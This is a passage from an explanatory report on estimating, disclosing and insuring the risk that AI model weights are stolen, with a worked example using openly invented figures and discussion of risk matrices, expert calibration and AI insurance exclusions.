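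Most of what outsiders need to know is less sensitive. Intelligence services already have a fair idea of what they can break into, so Anthropic gave them little help by saying that ASL-3 did not cover attacks by them. Customers and governments learned much more from that statement. An estimate of the likelihood of theft would also help an attacker little, unless it pointed to a particular weakness.

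Some disclosures improve security. Anthropic's 2024 list included honeypots such as fake copies of the weights. A thief who knows that such copies exist, but not where they are, has to doubt whether any file is real.

The best argument for disclosure is that people outside the company bear much of the loss. If criminals steal a model and use it to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer first, though they had no part in deciding how well to protect the weights. They may not be compensated either. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

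Developers also have selfish reasons not to disclose a weakness, since admitting it can lose them sales or help someone sue them. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company is withholding a detail to thwart thieves or to avoid embarrassment. Internal checks are often weak too. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies zero on involving internal auditors in their frameworks, and no company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

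Developers can let others check sensitive details without publishing them. SB 53 allows a developer to remove sensitive passages from its public framework, but the developer must keep the full version for five years and explain, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. Developers must also send California's emergency services office regular, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

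Outside assessors can examine a company and publish their conclusions without revealing the details. Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to its models to the AI evaluation non-profit METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic said in October that it could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. This makes it harder for the company to hide unfavourable findings. But a favourable report on a model's behaviour would not establish that its weights are safe from theft, because testing that requires access to networks, buildings and security logs.

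The trust that oversees Anthropic can now also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This prevents managers from choosing a lenient reviewer on their own, although the trust is part of Anthropic's governance and does not represent the public.

Confidential reporting also creates a risk, because a regulator that holds detailed accounts of every leading developer's weaknesses is an obvious target for the intelligence services those developers cannot keep out. The regulator can reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive material at the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions, but it then has less evidence to consult if a theft later occurs.

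## How an organisation can estimate and report the risk that remains

The safety policies that AI developers had published by the end of 2025 gave no figure for the chance of theft, but an organisation can estimate one for its own systems even with poor data. The estimate will be rough, but it can show which route to a loss matters most and what another control would be worth, and it gives managers a definite figure to accept or refuse.

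### The method

Three established approaches each supply part of the method. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) explains how to estimate likelihood by combining the chance that someone will attempt an attack within a stated period with the chance that the attempt will do harm. Under ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard, an organisation sets its criteria for accepting risk and gives each risk an owner. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a model that expresses risk in money, based on the frequency and size of losses.

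Together they suggest these steps:

1. Name the asset and the loss. "A security breach" is too vague to estimate, whereas "an outsider obtains a usable copy of the weights" is specific enough.
2. List the routes by which that loss could happen, including routes through suppliers and staff.
3. For each route, estimate the yearly chance of the loss if there were no controls.
4. Lower each figure by the share of attacks that the controls stop in tests. Then add something back for failures that would defeat several controls at once.
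5. Combine the routes, and state the result as a range for a stated period, together with the size of the loss.
6. Compare the result with a tolerance that senior managers set before they saw it.
7. Reduce the risk, transfer part of it, avoid it or accept it, and record who decided.

Step 3, the estimate of inherent risk, is the least reliable. A company with good evidence of how often its current defences fail can estimate the residual risk directly. An estimate of the risk without controls is still useful because it shows how much the company depends on them.

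For step 2, NIST recommends writing scenarios that describe a particular attacker's series of actions, because some weaknesses matter only after an attacker has exploited others. The October 2026 breaches at the model host Fireworks AI are an example. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agents' work. According to Cursor, those records contained login details, which led to a tampered extension in its software marketplace. An entry reading "supplier breach" would not have prompted anyone to check the records for login details.

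### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A company has trained a model to check legal contracts and runs it on a cloud supplier's servers. It wants to estimate the risk that an outsider will obtain a usable copy of the model's weights. It expects that this would cost $4 million: $2.5 million in sales lost to a cheaper copy, $0.7 million for investigation and repairs, and $0.8 million for legal claims. It identifies three ways an outsider could obtain the weights and treats them as independent.

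| Route | Yearly chance without controls | Yearly chance with controls | Evidence for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | 10% | 2% | Testers with stolen passwords succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts |
| Supplier | 8% | 4% | The supplier's audit report and staff judgement |
| Insider | 2% | 1.5% | Staff judgement |
| At least one loss | 18.9% | 7.3% | Calculated from the rows above |

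The last row is 1 minus the product of the chances that each route causes no loss. Without controls, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − (0.90 × 0.92 × 0.98) = 18.9%. With controls, it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.96 × 0.985) = 7.3%. The supplier accounts for more than half of the remaining risk, although account takeover was the larger risk before the controls.

If nothing changes, the chance of at least one loss over three years is 1 − 0.9267³ = 20.4%. This figure is more useful than the annual one for a decision such as signing a three-year hosting contract.

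At $4 million per loss, a 7.3% annual chance gives an expected cost of about $293,000 a year. The company would lose nothing in most years and $4 million in about one year in 14. A large company could treat the average as a running cost, but a small one should also consider whether it could survive a $4 million loss.

The routes are unlikely to be fully independent. If there is also a 1% yearly chance that someone takes over the administrator account that manages all the controls and copies the weights, the total rises from 7.3% to 8.3%. Attackers may also change route when they meet a strong defence, which NIST calls threat shifting. The login controls in the example stop attackers who would otherwise have succeeded in 8% of years. If half of them try the supplier instead, and the supplier's controls stop half of those, the supplier's figure rises from 4% to 6%. Together, the two adjustments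 raise the yearly total to 10.2%. The calculations below use the simpler 7.3%, but a real assessment should include both adjustments.

Each input is also uncertain. The company's staff think the chances with controls could be as low as 1%, 2% and 0.5%, or as high as 4%, 8% and 4%. The combined yearly chance then ranges from about 3% to 15%. If the loss could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $10 million, the expected yearly loss is between about $52,000 and $1.5 million. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes together, so FAIR users commonly run a simulation that picks a value from each range thousands of times. They can then report how often the yearly loss exceeds a given sum.

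### What a clean record can prove

A record without thefts is evidence that theft is unlikely, but it is weak evidence if the record is short. Managers often give it too much weight, arguing that a theft must be unlikely because it has never happened to them.

Suppose a group of similar companies has had no thefts in 20 company-years, which could mean 20 companies for one year or four companies for five. If each company's yearly chance of theft were p, the chance of seeing no thefts would be (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the number of company-years and gives 15%. A yearly chance above about 15% is therefore hard to believe, but 10% is quite compatible with the record.

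The 15% is an upper bound and should not be used in the calculation as the best estimate. When a record shows no failures, reliability engineers often start by counting half a failure, which gives 0.5 / 20 = 2.5% a year. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 7.3%, the group would need about 41 company-years without a failure, and to show that it is below 1%, 300.

These calculations assume that companies detect every theft. If they notice only half of the thefts they suffer, the upper bound doubles to about 30%. In the Fireworks case, according to David, Uber said that an attacker had used the supplier's valid credentials to read driving-licence data without setting off its alerts. Companies may also discover a theft only after the quarter in which it happened has ended. Greig reports that Notion, another Fireworks customer, learned on 6 November, 13 days after the second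 intrusion at Fireworks, that intruders might have reached its customers' data.

The years must also be comparable and independent. A year without a breach in 2019 is weak evidence about attackers who now have capable AI agents. If twenty companies rely on the same host for a year, their records are closer to one observation than twenty, because a single breach could reach them all.

The public record of model weight theft is short and depends on how theft is defined. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public theft of model weights as of December 2025. Mistral's chief executive had confirmed that one of the company's models leaked in 2024, so the finding seems to hold only if "theft" excludes copying by someone who already had legitimate access. Fireworks said that the first of its breaches had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according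 to Claims Journal. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a complete leading model since the 2025 finding, but after the Fireworks breaches it is no longer safe to claim that nobody has stolen any weights.

Other companies' incidents are often more useful for estimating the size of a loss. According to Google's researchers, quoted by Greig, stolen access to models has led to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. A company that pays for models by use could start from those figures and adjust them for its own spending limits.

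### Expert estimates and tests

With so few incidents, much of an estimate has to come from judgement, and people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard business students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true values of various quantities. About 40% of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of the expected 2%. Practice with immediate feedback reduced the error but did not remove it.

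An organisation can make expert estimates of risk more reliable by asking several experts separately, before they discuss the question and begin to agree with the most senior person present. It can also ask them questions with known answers and give more weight to the experts whose ranges prove reliable. Each expert should write down a reason for each figure. If one expects a supplier breach every 10 years and another every 50, their reasons may show that only one of them counted the supplier's own suppliers.

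Averaging experts' estimates can hide important disagreements. RAND's experts, for example, disagreed about whether any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If half of a panel put the chance of theft at 5% and half at 80%, the average would be 42.5%, an estimate that nobody on the panel gave. A board would do better to see both figures and the reasons for them.

Red-team tests, in which hired attackers try to break in, give better evidence about controls. They measure how often attempts succeed but not how often real attackers will try, so the organisation must estimate that separately. They also leave more uncertainty than people expect. In the example, testers succeeded in 4 of 20 attempts, or 20%, but that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Multiplying the 10% starting figure by this range gives a yearly chance of 0.6% to 4.4%,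 close to the range the staff chose.

A test also covers only the attackers it imitates. Two professionals working for a week resemble the lower classes of attacker in RAND's scheme, so their failure is weak evidence that a team of a hundred would fail in a year. The organisation should record how long its staff took to notice and stop each attempt, and whether the testers had copied all the weights before they were stopped.

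NIST warns that controls can become less effective over time and that any assessment is valid only for a limited period. A new model, a new supplier or an incident at a similar company is a reason to reassess the risk ahead of schedule.

### Why coloured grids mislead

Many organisations don't calculate risk but place each one on a grid of likelihood against severity, with cells coloured green, amber or red. A grid is quick to fill in and easy to explain, and it may be good enough for sorting hundreds of minor risks.

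A risk matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose it labels anything below 10% a year "unlikely" and any loss between $1 million and $10 million "moderate", and colours that combination green. A 9% chance of losing $9.5 million is then green, with an expected cost of $855,000 a year. An 11% chance of losing $1.1 million falls into the next column and is amber, so a manager who follows the colours would spend money on that risk first, though its expected cost is only $121,000 a year.

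The risk analyst Tony Cox examined such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He showed that a typical grid may correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, and that it can do worse than chance when the more likely losses are smaller. This pattern is common in security, where losing a laptop is more likely than having model weights stolen but costs far less.

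Wide categories can also hide the effect of a control. On the example scale in NIST's guide, which runs from 0 to 100, "low" covers 5 to 20. If the scale is read as percentages, the contract company's 18.9% without controls and 7.3% with them are both "low". A board that saw only these labels might conclude that the controls had achieved nothing.

The colours in a risk grid also can't be added up, so the grid can't show whether thirty green risks together exceed what the organisation can bear. An organisation that likes grids can still use them to present its results, provided that it calculates the figures first and prints them in the cells.

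### Choosing a response and pricing a liability cap

Suppose the contract company will tolerate at most a 5% chance a year of losing more than $1 million. At 7.3%, it is over that limit and must either lower that chance or have someone with enough authority accept the excess.

The organisation could pay for a control that halves the supplier's figure to 2%. This would lower the total to 5.4% and cut the expected cost by about $77,000 a year. The control is therefore worth buying at $50,000 a year, but the total would still be slightly above the tolerance.

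Taking the weights off the supplier's servers would remove the supplier route, lower the total to about 3.5% and save an average of $154,000 a year. The company would then have to run its own servers, which many companies do less well than a specialist host. The calculation should therefore include any new risk from those servers.

A third option is to transfer the cost to the supplier, whose contract caps its liability at $1 million. With a 4% yearly chance of a theft through the supplier, the clause is worth at most 4% × $1 million = $40,000 a year, against an expected yearly loss from such thefts of $160,000. It is probably worth much less, because the company would have to prove that the theft came through the supplier and that the supplier had broken the contract. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, which make up most of this loss. Raising the cap to $4 million would increase the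 clause's value by at most $120,000 a year, so the company should not accept a fee increase of $150,000 for it on average cost alone.

None of this changes the 7.3% chance of a theft.

### What insurers cover

Insurance has the same limit, and it may cover less than the buyer expects. Two sources suggest that cyber policies pay more readily for responding to a theft than for the value of what the thief took. Embroker's *What cyber insurance doesn't cover* explains that these policies generally exclude stolen trade secrets and other intellectual property because the loss is hard to value. The insurer Beazley states in a guide to its own policy wording that cover for data recovery does not include the value of lost data that is not restored.

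In the example, such a policy might cover the investigation and the legal claims, $1.5 million in all, but not the $2.5 million in lost sales. If the company pays the first $250,000 itself, the policy would pay $1.25 million after a theft, which averages about $92,000 a year. A premium somewhat above that average could still be sensible for a company that might not survive paying these costs itself.

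Cover for AI is also changing quickly. For years, general business policies paid for some losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded it, which is known as "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover from a general liability policy for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but that nobody would know how widely they applied until policies came up for renewal.

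Even without exclusions, a general liability policy would rarely pay an owner for stolen weights. The exclusions matter more if a thief uses the model to hurt someone and the victim sues the owner.

Some insurers have gone further in other types of policy. The insurance law blog Policyholder Pulse describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley wrote for policies covering directors and professional errors. It bars claims arising from any use or development of AI, or from any statement or disclosure about it. A director sued by investors over a misleading claim about model security might therefore have no cover. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that cyber policies had not yet adopted similar exclusions. However, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) notes that most insurers' wording does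 not mention AI, so claims under cyber policies could also be disputed.

Insurers have reason to be cautious. Lyons points out that they have little loss history and that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims. A breach at a popular model host could also lead to many similar claims at once. Some insurers are selling dedicated AI cover instead, including Munich Re and the start-up Armilla, which works with Lloyd's, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Before relying on a policy, a company should describe its own theft scenario to the insurer and ask for a written answer on whether it would pay.

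### Accepting the remainder

The company bears any risk it does not avoid or transfer, whether or not anyone has decided to accept it. Risk acceptance makes bearing that risk a recorded decision by a named person. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard companies are certified against, requires the owner of each risk to approve the plan for treating it and to accept the risk that remains.

The risk's owner should be someone who can spend money on reducing it or stop the activity that causes it. In many companies the head of security can do neither, and ends up accepting risks on behalf of managers who wanted a product released sooner. In the example, the chief operating officer is a better choice because she could move the model off the supplier's servers. She needs the board's agreement to accept the risk because it exceeds the board's tolerance.

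A risk acceptance should state the estimated risk, the reason for accepting it, an end date and the events that would reopen the decision. Without an end date, a temporary exception can last for years. A dated record with an owner should catch oversights like LiteLLM's key, which was supposed to have been cancelled but was not.

A company can accept only its own losses in this way. The $4 million excludes harm to customers whose confidential contracts the model memorised, and to anyone a thief uses the model to attack. Those people need a usable description of the risk.

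### How people read words for probability

Most security statements describe likelihood in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, meant odds of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Researchers have since found the same problem among ordinary readers. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people in 24 countries sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines its probability words numerically. "Unlikely", for example, means a chance below 33%, and "very unlikely" one below 10%. Readers typically interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" events to be more probable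 than the scientists meant, and "very likely" ones to be less so. Printing the range next to the word brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. In an earlier experiment, the same group found that people's own views on climate change affected how they read the words.

Publishing a definition of "unlikely" elsewhere is therefore not enough, particularly as definitions differ. A 30% chance is "unlikely" under the IPCC's definition but not under NIST's, which places the term between 5 and 20 on its scale. A sales manager and a security engineer could agree that theft is "unlikely" and later discover that one meant 1% and the other 25%.

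The way a risk figure is expressed also affects how people judge it. In 2000, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. The refusal rate was 21% when clinicians were told the patient had a 20% chance of being violent, and 41% when they were told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent. Slovic had also found in 1978 that people were more willing to wear seat belts after reading about the risk over 50 years of driving than after reading about the same risk per trip. A company that reports only a 7.3% yearly risk may therefore make it seem smaller than one that reports the same risk as 20.4% over three years. Giving both figures is fairer, as is adding that about seven of every 100 companies in this position would suffer a theft in a year.

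### Rewriting "our model is encrypted and secure"

The contract company's website might describe its protection as "our model is encrypted and secure". The first half is true of the stored files but usually not of weights in use. The second half mentions no attacker, so nobody could ever check it. A better statement, using the invented figures, would read:

> We estimate a 3% to 15% chance that someone will obtain a usable copy of our model's weights in the next 12 months. Our best estimate is 7%, or about 20% over three years. This covers criminals, competitors and our own staff, but not attacks by intelligence services or attempts to imitate the model through its answers. The most likely route is a breach at our cloud supplier. We encrypt the stored weights, but the server has to decrypt them to run the model. We base the estimate on a test of our login controls in October 2026, the supplier's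 audit report and our staff's judgement. Our evidence about insiders is weak. Maria Keller, our chief operating officer, is responsible for this risk and will review it by 30 June 2027, or sooner if we change supplier or have an incident.

This version is much longer than the original, and a marketing department will probably dislike it, but it lets readers ask sensible questions, such as why intelligence services are excluded or what the supplier's auditor examined. The company should leave out the supplier's name and the details of how the testers got in.

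A board needs the same estimate, along with the likely financial loss and the options for reducing the risk. The directors should learn that the risk exceeds the 5% tolerance, that a theft would cost about $4 million and that insurance would cover perhaps $1.25 million of that. They should then see the two main options, a further control at the supplier or a move to the company's own servers, with the cost of each and the risk each would leave. They also need to know which input matters most, in this case the supplier's 4%, which rests largely on a document the supplier provided.

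Customers want to know whether the model could reveal their contracts, how soon the company would tell them about a theft, and how much it would pay them. An estimate of the company's lost sales is of little use to them. They also need to know how they can reduce the risk themselves, such as by removing clients' names before uploading a file. If the company has not tested whether its model memorises contracts, it should say so, because customers will otherwise assume that the estimate covers that risk.

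A report for a regulator should also show how the company reached its estimate, including each input and its source, both failed and successful tests, and any changes since the last assessment. A regulator is also responsible for people who have no contract with the company, so the report should separately describe the harm a thief could do with the model. NIST notes that stating the method and the reason for each value lets other experts repeat the assessment.

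All versions of the report must use the same estimate. If the company tells its board that the risk is 7% but describes itself to customers as "highly secure", it is misleading those customers, and the board paper would be damaging evidence if one of them sued.

### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Many security professionals distrust figures like these. They argue that most of the inputs are guesses, and that multiplying them produces a number that looks precise but adds no knowledge. A board may forget the range, remember the 7.3%, and treat it as a measurement. Managers who want a project approved can also adjust the inputs until the total falls below the tolerance. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement".

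The objection that 7.3% is too precise is valid. The decimal is useful for checking the arithmetic, but the organisation should publish the range first, followed by "about 7%". The objection that the inputs can be manipulated is also valid, so someone who does not depend on the project should set them. The organisation should keep the original figures so that later readers can see what changed.

But describing the risk in words still involves guessing. An expert who calls a theft "unlikely" has guessed its probability without telling anyone the number, as Kent discovered. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) also found, in a study of nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events, that rounding the forecasts to a few broad categories made them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Those forecasters had practice and clear answers to learn from, which people who estimate the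 chance of a secret theft mostly lack. The study is therefore better evidence for using numbers than for the accuracy of any particular company's numbers.

A rough range is often enough for a decision. Moving the weights off the supplier's servers lowers the contract company's estimated risk from 3–15% to about 1.5–8%, before counting any new risk from running its own servers. If the move is cheap, it is worthwhile at either end of the range. If it costs $150,000 a year, the decision depends on whether the supplier's figure is nearer 2% or 8%, and the company should pay for better evidence about the supplier before deciding.

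For some attackers, a developer cannot give a useful range. Its estimate of the chance that a top intelligence service could steal a leading model within a year might run from 1% to 80%, and critics would be right to reject an average taken from that range. In such cases, the developer should say that it cannot give a meaningful figure, describe what a thief could do with the model, and plan for the possibility of theft.
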